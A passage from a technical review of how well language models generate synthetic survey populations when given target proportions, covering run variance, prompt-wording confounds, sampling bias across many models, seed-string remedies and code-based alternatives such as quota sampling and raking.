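Each figure for full attribute simulation comes from a single run. Zhao and colleagues ran their partial attribute simulations three times and reported standard deviations. They considered this unnecessary for full attribute simulation because, in their view, the many batches in each run provide enough variation for a stable result.

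A hundred batches average out much of the random variation. If each batch came from a separate request, a researcher could also use them to estimate error bars, by drawing 100 batches at random from the run, with repeats allowed, recalculating the score, and doing this a thousand times to see how much it varies. The published scores have no error bars. If a model wrote all the batches in one response, an odd choice early on could also affect everything after it, and only a second run would reveal that.

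The three-run experiments give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. In partial attribute simulation without example answers, the standard deviation was between 0.006 and 0.020 on the General Social Survey, between 0.0003 and 0.034 on Trell, and between 0.016 and 0.080 on RECS, depending on the model. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. If scores for whole tables varied as much, six of the twelve changes on these datasets would be more than twice that standard deviation, five of them gains and one a loss.

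GPT-4 Turbo's gains on the General Social Survey and Trell would be among the five, as would Llama 3.1's jump on RECS. GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 0.0019 on RECS would be indistinguishable from no gain. This measure is crude, because a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain and this one comes from a different task. Still, it suggests that some of the gains are more than noise, but that counting all 13 as successes is too generous.

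Generating a whole population repeatedly doesn't take much work. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) simulated a survey of 20 security practitioners and generated ten synthetic populations per model with identical prompts.

### The numbers or the wording?

Even a perfectly measured gain would not show that the proportions caused it, because the two prompts also differ in their wording.

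A separate experiment by Zhao and colleagues with Llama 3.1 suggests that wording alone can affect accuracy. They added phrases such as "Considering the environmental policies of the United States in 2022" to General Social Survey questions. This example contains no proportions or other statistics. Accuracy on four spending questions rose by 6.67 to 23.62 percent. Two of those questions, on the environment and big cities, also covered target attributes in the comparison of whole tables.

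That experiment measured how often the model gave the same answer as a real respondent, not how well its answers matched the overall distribution. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the distributional fit on General Social Survey questions. The added phrases may therefore have made the distribution better or worse, but prompt wording clearly has effects large enough to take seriously.

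One reason to expect the proportions to help is that they may give a model information it lacks. The same paper describes asking three models for the published answer distributions of the 2022 General Social Survey, the edition in LLM-S³, with instructions to answer only if they recalled the figures. Every model replied that it did not, in all ten attempts per question. However, a model's report about its own memory is weak evidence, and these instructions made refusing easy.

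Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, examined how easily a change in wording can look like a real effect. They gave language models the profiles of invented shoppers and asked whether each shopper would be interested in a product that a customer had described. They wrote 50 paraphrases of a message about wanting to buy sneakers, split them in half, and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves described the same product, so a standard test at the 5 percent level should have found a difference about 5 percent of the time, but in some set-ups it found one more than 80 percent of the time.

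The tests fail because they treat each shopper as independent evidence. A slightly more enthusiastic paraphrase can move many shoppers in the same direction, and adding more shoppers then makes the researcher more confident in an effect caused only by the wording.

LLM-S³ compared prompts with and without proportions using four models on four datasets, and 13 of the 16 results improved with proportions. If the results were independent and proportions made no difference, the chance of 13 or more improvements would be about 1 percent. But the four models received the same prompts, so there are only four pairs of prompts, one for each dataset. The average change was positive for all four datasets. This is not strong evidence, since four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. That calculation also accounts only for accidental differences in wording. It can't rule out that naming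 the attributes or asking for plausible combinations, rather than supplying proportions, helped on every dataset.

### A control experiment

Researchers could separate these explanations by running four versions of the prompt:

- the zero-context prompt;
- the context-enhanced prompt with the attributes named but no proportions;
- the full context-enhanced prompt;
- the same prompt with false proportions.

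The version with false proportions is the most informative. In the RECS prompt, for example, a researcher could swap the shares of retired and part-time householders, so that 9 percent are retired and 33 percent work part-time. The prompt would have the same length, instructions and numbers, but those two proportions would be wrong. If the score stayed as high as with the true proportions, the gain would have come from the wording. If it fell to the zero-context level or below, the model must have been using the numbers.

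If an attribute has little to do with the target, the score might not change even for a model that followed the supplied proportions perfectly. Researchers can solve this problem by reweighting real survey records to the false proportions and calculating the expected change. If swapping the two shares lowers average electricity use by 3 percent in the reweighted survey, the generated table should show a drop of about 3 percent. A much larger change would suggest that the model relies on stereotypes of retired people, and no change would suggest that it doesn't use the list.

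A model might also detect that the proportions are wrong and ignore them. To guard against this, researchers could use realistic proportions, such as those of a state with unusually old residents, while still describing the population as the whole country.

Each version of the prompt would need several wordings. Helm and Priebe propose a test that averages the results for each wording, then randomly reverses the signs of these averages to see how often chance produces an effect as large as the observed one. With five pairs of wordings, there are only 32 ways to assign the signs, so even if all five pairs agree, the *p*-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six pairs, it can be as low as 0.03. They also found that, for the same number of requests, using 20 wordings with five repeats each detected real differences better than using five wordings with 20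 repeats each.

This is affordable. Six wordings of four prompt versions make 24 runs per model and dataset, where Zhao and colleagues had two.

### Similar comparisons

Barr and colleagues found a much larger improvement when they gave GPT-4o statistics about surgery patients. Without the statistics, only 2 of the 13 columns in the generated table were statistically indistinguishable from the real data, and one of those was the patient's serial number. With them, 12 of the 13 columns were statistically indistinguishable.

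| | Without statistics | With statistics | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion during surgery | 50.2% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Diabetes | 49.9% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| High blood pressure | 49.1% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Average weight | 97.4 kg | 61.7 kg | 61.8 kg |

Barr and colleagues put the statistics for nearly all the columns they scored in the prompt, so this result doesn't show whether supplying proportions for some attributes improves estimates of others. The only exceptions were the serial number and BMI, which GPT-4o calculated from height and weight. LLM-S³ supplied proportions for some attributes and scored others. Using a supplied figure to improve an estimate of something else is harder than copying it.

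The table made without statistics is also a suspiciously poor baseline. Ages ranged from 18 to 89 with an average of 53.5, heights from 150 to 199 centimeters with an average of 174.5, and weights from 45 to 149 kilograms with an average of 97.4. All three averages are at or very near the midpoint of the range, and about half of the patients had each yes-or-no condition. A short computer program that drew every value with equal probability would produce similar results. Barr and colleagues used ChatGPT, which can write and run code, rather than the programming interface, so GPT-4o probably generated the table this way. If so, the baseline is weak evidence of how accurately the model itself can describe surgery patients, and the improvement is partly a result of comparing against careless code.

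The medical comparison by Ilaty and colleagues has a cleaner design than LLM-S³ in one respect, because its statistical prompt adds statistics to the descriptive prompt without rewriting it. Overall, the statistics helped as often as they hurt, but the results varied by dataset. Quality rose in 10 of 16 cases on the stroke data and in only 2 of 11 on the cirrhosis data.

The cirrhosis data have 20 columns, compared with 12 for stroke and 9 for diabetes, so their list of statistics was probably the longest. Small models may have had trouble using it all. With statistics, Llama 3.1 8B scored the same on diabetes, 0.01 higher on stroke and 0.18 lower on cirrhosis. In LLM-S³, the same model improved on two datasets and got worse on the other two. For a model of this size, adding statistics seems about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

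### What about newer models?

The models in LLM-S³ date from 2023 and 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated its comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Anderson and colleagues, who cite the benchmark, used newer models but did not put proportions in the prompt.

The closest substitute is *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which covers vaccination surveys and includes Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers compared ordinary prompts with prompts that contained information about clusters of respondents in the real survey. The ordinary prompts consistently produced vaccination rates that were too high, whether or not they included a few examples, and adding the cluster information improved the results. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data closest to the real survey, but in two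 survey waves it overestimated one cluster and underestimated another, while GPT-3.5 Turbo made the opposite errors.

That is encouraging for putting survey information into a prompt in general. It is weaker evidence for supplying proportions, because a description of clusters also includes which characteristics go together. A county planner with only published totals could not write such a prompt.

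It is hard to predict how current models would do. They follow detailed instructions better than the models in LLM-S³, so they might make more use of the proportions. They also contain more information about many populations, which leaves less room for improvement. The BRFSS health survey would be a good test, because Anderson and colleagues have published their code and prompts, and their models got the age distribution nearly right but made large errors on health insurance. Adding each state's real shares of age, income and education to the prompts would show whether the insurance errors shrink.

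## Do models reproduce the proportions they are given?

Supplying proportions can correct the composition of a table only if the model writes its records in those proportions. This can't be checked for the LLM-S³ energy prompt, because its output had no columns for the supplied attributes. GPT-4o reproduced the statistics of the surgery patients in Seoul, but it probably did so by running code.

### Stating a proportion and producing it

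A model can state a proportion correctly and still write records that don't follow it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with the share of Black Americans. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the two abilities separately using a biased coin. They gave models the probability of heads, then asked them either to state it or to write out 30 flips. Both kinds of response matched the given probability fairly well. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to "H" as its next word, which determines how often a request for a single flip returns heads. That probability was often far from the one in the prompt.

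They repeated the comparison with real opinions by asking models how groups such as Democrats or women answer survey questions. The table shows the average total variation distance (TVD) between the models' answers and the real ones.

| | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
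| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |

The next-word probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer an equal share, which would score 0.363. Part of the gap between the first two columns is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the real answers would differ from them by 0.115 on average. This sampling error could explain most of the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not for Claude.

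The gap persists in newer models. On nine tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described a population more accurately than they simulated it one person at a time. Models trained specifically on human behavior data tended to be more accurate when simulating the population one person at a time.

### Why separate requests repeat themselves

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a prompt asks for a coin flip that lands heads 30 percent of the time, separate requests will reproduce that rate only if the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.30. Stating 30 percent in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will.

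*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tested a coin flip with targets of 30 percent heads and 70 percent tails, in ten runs of 100 separate requests each. GPT-4o's divergence from the target was the same in every run and equal to that of a model that always answers tails. If a model likewise always chose the largest category in the RECS employment list, it would make every householder a full-time worker.

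Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to pick a digit from 0 to 9, with each digit equally likely. The model put 97 percent of the probability on two digits. The version without assistant training gave each digit between 5 and 14 percent.

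Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the software picks a word. Raising it pushes all the options toward equal shares, whatever the target proportions are, and never changes their order. If a model gives "Asian" a higher probability than "Hispanic" as the next word, no temperature will make it write more Hispanic people than Asian people. Gu, De and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10, where 1 is a common default. The samples still failed their tests, and at the highest settings the models often couldn't follow the output format.

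Newer models have the same weakness. Gu, De and colleagues told three Gemini models to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and made 1,024 separate calls. Gemini 3 Flash chose its least favored server about 3 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose theirs about 0.1 percent of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, on network-coloring puzzles with many valid solutions. All of its answers were correct, but eight attempts at the same puzzle produced only 1.16 different solutions on average. The puzzles have no target proportions, so this result only shows how little the answers vary.

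### The audit of eleven models

The largest test of this kind is *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* by Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), a different team from the one behind LLM-S³. They asked 11 models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. They tested both batch generation, where a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, and independent requests, where it wrote one number in each of 1,000 separate calls. A result passed if a test at the 1 percent level found no significant difference from the target distribution.

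| Model | Passed in batches | Passed with independent requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-OSS | 13% each | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 3 | 7% each | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% |

The median model passed 7 percent of the distributions in batches, or one in 15. With independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none. GPT-4o's lead may be partly luck, since each result comes from a single batch. The lead also disappeared at the lower temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, where GPT-4o passed none.

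These pass rates make the task look harder than it is for survey tables, because eight of the 15 distributions are mathematically awkward and unlike most survey columns. On the three simplest (a flat distribution, a bell curve and a biased coin), the models passed 11 of 33 batch tests.

The biased coin is the closest match to an attribute like sex. The target was 70 percent ones and 30 percent zeros. The median model's share of ones was off by about 6 percentage points in batches and about 31 points with independent requests. The second error is close to the 30 points that would result from answering "one" every time.

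Zhao, Du and Wang also asked three models to generate pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.5. When they did so in batches, all three models passed the test for one of the two numbers alone. None passed the same test on only the pairs in which the other number was positive, where the result also depends on how the two numbers are related.

### Fixed bias, correction and drift

For independent requests, Zhao, Du and Wang split the expected error after *N* samples into two parts:

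error(*N*) ≈ bias + *c* / √*N*

The error in the proportions comes from bias and sampling noise. Bias is the gap between the proportion the model tends to write and the target, and making more requests reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose a prompt asks for 20 percent Hispanic people and the model tends to write 6 percent, a bias of 14 points. With 100 requests, chance typically moves the result by about 2.4 points in either direction. With 10,000 requests, chance moves it by about 0.24 points, but the bias is still 14 points.

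In a batch, the earlier rows are part of the text the model continues, so it can correct itself. After eight men and two women, a woman becomes a more likely next row. Zhao, Du and Wang describe the error of a batch as

error(*N*) = error(*N*₀) − correction + drift

The shortest batch tested, *N*₀, has 50 numbers. Correction is the largest drop in error from *N*₀ to any length up to *N*, and drift is how much the error has risen from that lowest point to *N*. For example, if the error is 0.20 at 50 numbers, 0.12 at its lowest point at 300, and 0.17 at 1,000, then at 1,000 the correction is 0.08 and the drift is 0.05.

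Any curve can be divided in this way, so the division doesn't explain why the error rises. But the rise matters when choosing a batch size. Zhao, Du and Wang tested DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 on batches of 50 to 2,000 numbers and found that accuracy improved at first, then got steadily worse beyond about 1,000.

They report that the error also grew with *N* for independent requests, which is harder to believe. Separate calls have no information about how many others there are, and their own formula implies that the error should fall toward the bias as *N* grows. The increase was probably due to chance or to a change in the service between calls.

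Correction also makes rows too regular. When Gu, De and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write long lists of random digits, some lists repeated a pattern every ten digits. This repetition does little harm to a table's overall proportions. It is more serious that the first values in each batch didn't follow the target, presumably because the model had no earlier values to correct for. In a table made from 100 batches of 20 rows, the first row of each batch adds up to 5 percent of the data.

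### Census targets in the prompt

Zhao, Du and Wang then ran a test much closer to context-enhanced generation. They asked six models to write instructions for an image generator, each describing one person in a coat. The prompt gave U.S. census shares for gender and for race and ethnicity, a bell curve for height, and seven equally likely coat colors, and it told the model to sample each attribute from the given distribution. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests.

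| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 49.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 29.3 | 31.7 | 2.8 | 21.3 |
| White (%) | 57.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 70.5 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| Hispanic (%) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| Black (%) | 12.6 | 24.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 15.6 |
| Asian (%) | 6.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
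| Other (%) | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spread of heights (standard deviation, cm) | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

GPT-4o's synthetic population was 75 percent men and included no Hispanic people, while Llama 4's was 97 percent women. For race and ethnicity, the total variation distance (TVD) from the target ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3 to 0.39 for GPT-4o. A random sample of 1,000 people would typically be about 0.02 away. Equal shares for all five groups would have been slightly closer to the census figures than GPT-4o's population was.

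Heights varied far too little in every case. Coat colors were no better: 96 percent of Llama 3.3's coats were green.

The prompt may have caused some of these errors. It illustrated the output format with one sample record, a Hispanic woman 165 centimeters tall in a blue coat. GPT-4o generated no Hispanic people, no blue coats and few women, so the example may have made those traits less likely. Llama 4 may have copied the example, since it generated mostly women and more than twice the target share of Hispanic people. Using a different sample record in each request would show how much the example mattered.

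Handling four attributes at once could also have been too hard for the models. An appendix reports results for five of them, excluding GPT-4o, when they were asked for one attribute at a time. Of the 20 results, only DeepSeek's 51.9 percent men passed. The other four models did worse on gender than when asked for all four attributes together.

| Men (%), target 49.5 | All four attributes | Gender only |
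|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 | 29.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 31.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 21.3 | 0.2 |

For race and ethnicity, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with one attribute at a time, and the other three models did worse. The direction of the errors also changed. The Hispanic share fell from 43 percent to 6 percent with Llama 4, and the Black share rose from 11 percent to 26 percent with DeepSeek. A researcher can't measure a model's bias once and subtract it from later tables, because a different prompt may produce a different bias.

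### Does this apply to survey tables?

These demographic results come from requests for one person at a time, the worst case for following proportions. Researchers usually generate survey tables in batches, such as the 20 rows of LLM-S³ or the 75 of Anderson and colleagues, whose models got the sex ratio almost exactly right without being given any figures. The prompts behind these results also told the model to sample every attribute independently, while a survey prompt asks for realistic combinations.

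No published study appears to have given a model the proportions of several attributes, had it write survey records in small batches, and measured how closely the records matched those proportions. Judging from the coin sequences and the audit, a model would probably get attributes with two or three common categories roughly right, and do worst on rare categories and the spread of numerical attributes such as age.

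*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) provides the closest evidence on survey records. Robinson gave two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the demographic profiles of 2,000 people in the European Social Survey and had them answer 19 questions for each person, with either one or ten people per request. Because the profiles were fixed, the study tests the models' answers and not the demographic composition of the synthetic population.

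Generating ten people per request instead of one brought the distributions of individual answers closer to the real ones for both models on all three surveys Robinson used. The improvement was small for Qwen on the European survey, where the average error fell from 0.127 to 0.115. But batching also strengthened the correlations between answers, which were already too strong. Their average strength was 0.19 among real people. In Qwen's answers it rose from 0.36 with one person per request to 0.46 with ten, and in Llama's from 0.36 to 0.60.

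Robinson then showed that the earlier answers were one cause. The models received nine completed respondents, each with a BMI and daily minutes spent sitting, and generated a tenth. In one version heavier people sat more, and in another the same values were paired so that heavier people sat less. Across many repetitions, the correlation between BMI and sitting time among Qwen's new respondents was 0.96 with the first pairing and −0.67 with the second.

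Access to earlier rows can help a model keep its proportions, but it can also make the model repeat an accidental pattern. If the first few retired people in a batch happen to be rich, the later ones may be too. When Robinson hid the earlier answers from the models, the correlations became more accurate and the individual distributions became less accurate. A researcher who chooses a batch size by checking only the individual distributions would miss the loss of accuracy in the correlations.

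### The earlier results with 100 samples

Zhao, Du and Wang say that *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) seems to suggest that leading models can approximate target distributions. Their own findings differ, which they attribute to the earlier study's smaller samples, five simple distributions and reliance on batches.

There is less disagreement than this implies. Gu, Pang and colleagues concluded that models understand probability distributions but sample from them poorly. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Vicuna on short scenarios that asked for, say, 100 rolls of a die or a student's next 100 test scores. GPT-4 passed 40 percent of the time on a bell curve and never on the die. The average pass rate across all models and distributions was 11 percent, the same as the average for batches in the later audit.

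The earlier test was also easier to pass because its samples were smaller. A coin meant to land heads 70 percent of the time can be off by about 12 points and still pass with 100 samples, but by only about 4 points with 1,000. If anything, the equal averages mean the newer models did somewhat better, although the two studies used different distributions.

### Getting randomness out of the model

Several remedies leave the sampling to the model but change how it chooses. Misaki and Akiba tell the model to write a random-looking string first, then calculate its answer from the string. For example, it could add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by 100 and keep the remainder. Women are 54 percent of householders in the RECS list, so remainders from 0 to 53 would mean a woman and those from 54 to 99 a man. The string can vary between requests even when a direct answer would not.

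In Misaki and Akiba's hardest test, one of nine options had a 36 percent share and the others 8 percent each. The technique reduced GPT-4o's Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.290 to 0.034. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, the divergence fell from 0.138 to 0.018. A real random number generator scored 0.014, because 100 draws rarely match a target exactly. Misaki and Akiba warn, however, that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong.

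The strings aren't very random either. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,000 supposedly random characters from each of six models. Claude Opus 4.6 used only 68 of the 95 available characters, and Kimi K2.5 used 29. Another model kept starting its strings with the same eight characters.

A method published in August 2026 uses two 16-character strings. The model shuffles each string and compares them position by position, writing 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. It then treats the ones and zeros as a binary number and scales it to between 0 and 1. For example, with four characters, the digits 1011 stand for 11, and 11 divided by 16 is 0.69. If white people are assigned the range from 0 to 0.575 and Hispanic people the range from 0.575 to 0.775,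 the synthetic person is Hispanic.

The comparison cancels much of the bias because both strings favor the same characters. If they are independent and γ is the chance that two characters are identical, then

P(1) = (1 − γ) / 2

With 95 equally likely characters, this is 0.495. Even if one pair in twenty were identical, it would be 0.475. The weak point is the assumption that the two strings are independent, because the first is already in the model's context when it generates the second.

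Guo and colleagues compared the generated numbers with the target distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For 200 numbers drawn at random from the target distribution, the statistic would be below 0.096 about 95 percent of the time.

| | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, flat distribution | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
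| Claude Opus 4.6, bell curve | 0.653 | 0.476 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, flat distribution | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bell curve | 0.485 | 0.232 | 0.095 |

Claude scored 0.717 on direct requests, about what a model would score by returning nearly the same number every time. Across five models and five distributions, using two strings gave the best result in 24 of 25 cases. Gemini's average was below 0.096 for four of the five distributions, while Claude's was not below 0.096 for any of them.

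These two models only produced numbers. Guo and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the census targets, using a simplified version of the method that skips the shuffling.

| | Target | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 49.5 | 22.2 | 16.4 | 52.3 |
| White (%) | 57.5 | 17.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Hispanic (%) | 20.0 | 48.0 | 39.3 | 29.7 |
| Black (%) | 12.6 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 19.1 |
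| Asian (%) | 6.5 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Spread of heights (cm) | 10.0 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 11.9 |

Using one string had made the gender balance worse, but using two nearly corrected it. The TVD for race and ethnicity fell from 0.43 to 0.16, still about twice Qwen3's TVD in the original test without the method. The larger Qwen3.5-27B might do better, because in the number tests it carried out the comparison step correctly at least 95 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 79 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

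In the census test, the model used a separate pair of strings for each attribute. If it did this for age and employment in a survey table, it would match both lists of proportions but make far too many young people retired, as independent draws do. To avoid this, it would have to choose employment from shares that depend on age, which the usual lists don't contain. The method is also slow, since 2,000 households with four attributes would need 8,000 pairs of strings.

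Models can also be trained further to match the distributions of human answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found that the improvement from this training carried over to new questions in the same domain. But the trained models could get worse at unrelated tasks, including creative writing, and the training requires real human answers.

The most reliable remedy is to supply the randomness from outside the model. When Guo and colleagues replaced the models' strings with strings generated by a computer program, accuracy improved in every case they tested, and Claude's score on the flat distribution fell to 0.055. Gu, De and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt, so the model only had to look up which category the number fell in. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could then choose among ten equally likely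 digits without a detectable error, and a 32-billion-parameter version also followed a list of unequal shares.

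## Is it better to impose the proportions outside the model?

Imposing the proportions outside the model is better for attributes whose real proportions are known. A short program can make exactly 54 percent of 2,000 synthetic householders women, which models often fail to do when the figure is only in the prompt. It is less clear which approach gives the best joint distribution or the best estimates of target attributes.

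### Drawing the attributes with code

The simplest alternative fixes the composition before the model writes anything:

1. The researcher finds official figures for the attributes that matter.
2. For each synthetic person, a program draws a set of attributes at random, in proportion to those figures.
3. The program puts the attributes in a prompt, and the model fills in the rest of the record or answers the survey questions.

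With 2,000 records, chance would typically move the share of women by about one percentage point. Fixed quotas remove even that error. For the household energy survey (RECS), the program would assign 1,082 women and 918 men in random order.

Random silicon sampling works this way and is cheap. Sun and colleagues generated 5,441 responses in an hour for $0.70. When they used only 108 artificial respondents, Trump led with 51.6 percent, although Biden had won every full-size run. They suggest starting with at least 200 respondents, which still leaves a margin of error of about 7 points.

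Their program drew each attribute from its own marginal distribution, so it lost the links between attributes. Where individual records are available, a program can keep those links by sampling whole records. *GTA* (2026), a traffic simulation, starts from a weighted German travel survey. It scales the weights so that they add up to the desired population size, then converts them to whole numbers of copies. A record with a scaled weight of 2.3 gets two copies and has roughly a 30 percent chance of a third. A language model then writes a description of each person that matches their attributes.

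*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) describes a similar method for simulating elections. The program draws age, sex, province, education and marital status together from a 2 percent sample of the 2020 Korean census. Later stages add attributes such as occupation and news source, then political beliefs. Because the stages are separate, researchers can check the population's composition before adding anything else.

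Even accurate sampling produces an unrepresentative population if the source table doesn't match the target population. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, drew basic profiles from the Adult Income Dataset, a standard machine-learning dataset based on 1994 census data, and had a DeepSeek model add the details. They acknowledge that the dataset's composition differs considerably from that of today's population. The difference mattered little for their study of simulated personalities, but it would matter in a survey.

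The model can also introduce errors in the parts it fills in. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that simulated U.S. presidential elections moved further from the real results as models wrote more of each voter's profile. With the most model-written detail, every state voted Democratic. This is a reason to have code assign every attribute for which good figures exist, including ones that seem incidental.

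### Asking the model for probabilities

Often the published figures don't show how the attributes combine. Sidorenko proposes having the model estimate this explicitly. For a table of Californians by age and ethnicity, the method has three steps:

1. The model gives the share of the population in each age group.
2. For each age group, it gives the share of people in each ethnic group.
3. A program draws an age group for each row, then draws an ethnicity using the shares for that age group.

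In symbols, the program samples from

P(age, ethnicity) = P(age) × P(ethnicity | age)

Sidorenko tested imposing the proportions outside the model with GPT-4o, generating 10,000 rows five times, and compared it with having the model write the whole dataset. The table below shows the Latino share of each age group and the total variation distance (TVD) from the real ethnic mix, calculated from the published percentages.

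| Age group | Latino, real (%) | Latino, from probabilities (%) | Latino, whole table (%) | TVD, from probabilities | TVD, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 18.0 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 18–24 | 50.2 | 40.7 | 17.7 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 25–54 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 18.1 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 55–64 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 18.7 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 65 and over | 22.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The figures don't support Sidorenko's claim that the whole-table output "broadly mimics" the structure of the real data. The six ethnic groups had close to equal shares of every age group, between 11 and 20 percent each. Native Americans are about 0.5 percent of Californians but made up at least 11 percent of every age group in the table. Requesting one value at a time gave even worse results, with nobody under 18 or over 54 and nearly everyone Asian.

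None of these prompts included real proportions, so the test shows an improvement over zero-context generation and says nothing directly about context-enhanced generation. It is also a favorable case, because the ethnic make-up of California is very well documented. When Plečko and colleagues asked models for less familiar probabilities, such as diabetes rates by age and weight, the answers were much less accurate. (Sidorenko works for MOSTLY AI, a synthetic-data company.)

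The method guarantees that the rows follow the probabilities the model gives, apart from sampling noise. Those probabilities may be wrong, but a researcher can correct them before generating any rows. For example, a researcher who has the real age distribution can use it in place of the model's estimate in the first step, leaving the model to estimate only ethnicity within each age group.

The California table needs six lists of probabilities, however many rows it has. But the number of lists grows quickly with the number of columns. The four supplied attributes in RECS would need 73 lists: one for sex, 2 for age given sex, 14 for employment given both, and 56 for state given all three. A fifth column for electricity use would need another 2,856, more than one for each of the 2,000 households. The researcher would have to simplify, for example by assuming that electricity use depends only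 on state and age.

### Generating freely, then raking

A researcher can also let the model write a table with the wrong proportions, then correct them by raking. The invented population of 100 adults in the first section has 52 women and 57 employed people. Suppose a model instead writes 100 records with 40 women and 70 employed people.

| | Employed women | Other women | Employed men | Other men | All women | All employed |
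|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Round 1, sex | 26.0 | 26.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 | 52.0 | 66.0 |
| Round 1, employment | 22.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 10.1 | 55.3 | 57.0 |
| Round 2, sex | 21.1 | 30.9 | 37.1 | 10.9 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Round 2, employment | 20.7 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 11.2 | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| After many rounds | 20.4 | 31.6 | 36.6 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 57.0 |
| Real population | 26.0 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 |

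The first step multiplies the weight of every woman by 1.3 (52 divided by 40) and of every man by 0.8 (48 divided by 60). The number of women is now right, but there are 66 employed people instead of 57. The next step multiplies the weight of every employed person by 0.86 and of everyone else by 1.26. That makes the number of women slightly wrong again, so the cycle repeats. After two rounds, both totals are within half a person of their targets.

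The cells inside the table are still wrong. In the generated records, employed men outnumber men without jobs five to one, while women are evenly split. The odds of being employed are therefore five times as high for men as for women, compared with 1.8 times in the real population. Each raking step multiplies a whole row or column by the same number, so this ratio of odds stays at 5 however many rounds the researcher runs.

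Raking lowers the table's TVD from 0.19 to 0.11. But a program that drew sex and employment independently would have produced about 30 employed women and a TVD of 0.07. When a model greatly exaggerates the link between two attributes, ignoring the link can be more accurate than raking the model's table. If the model had got the odds ratio right, raking would have recovered all four real cells exactly, even if the model's totals were badly wrong.

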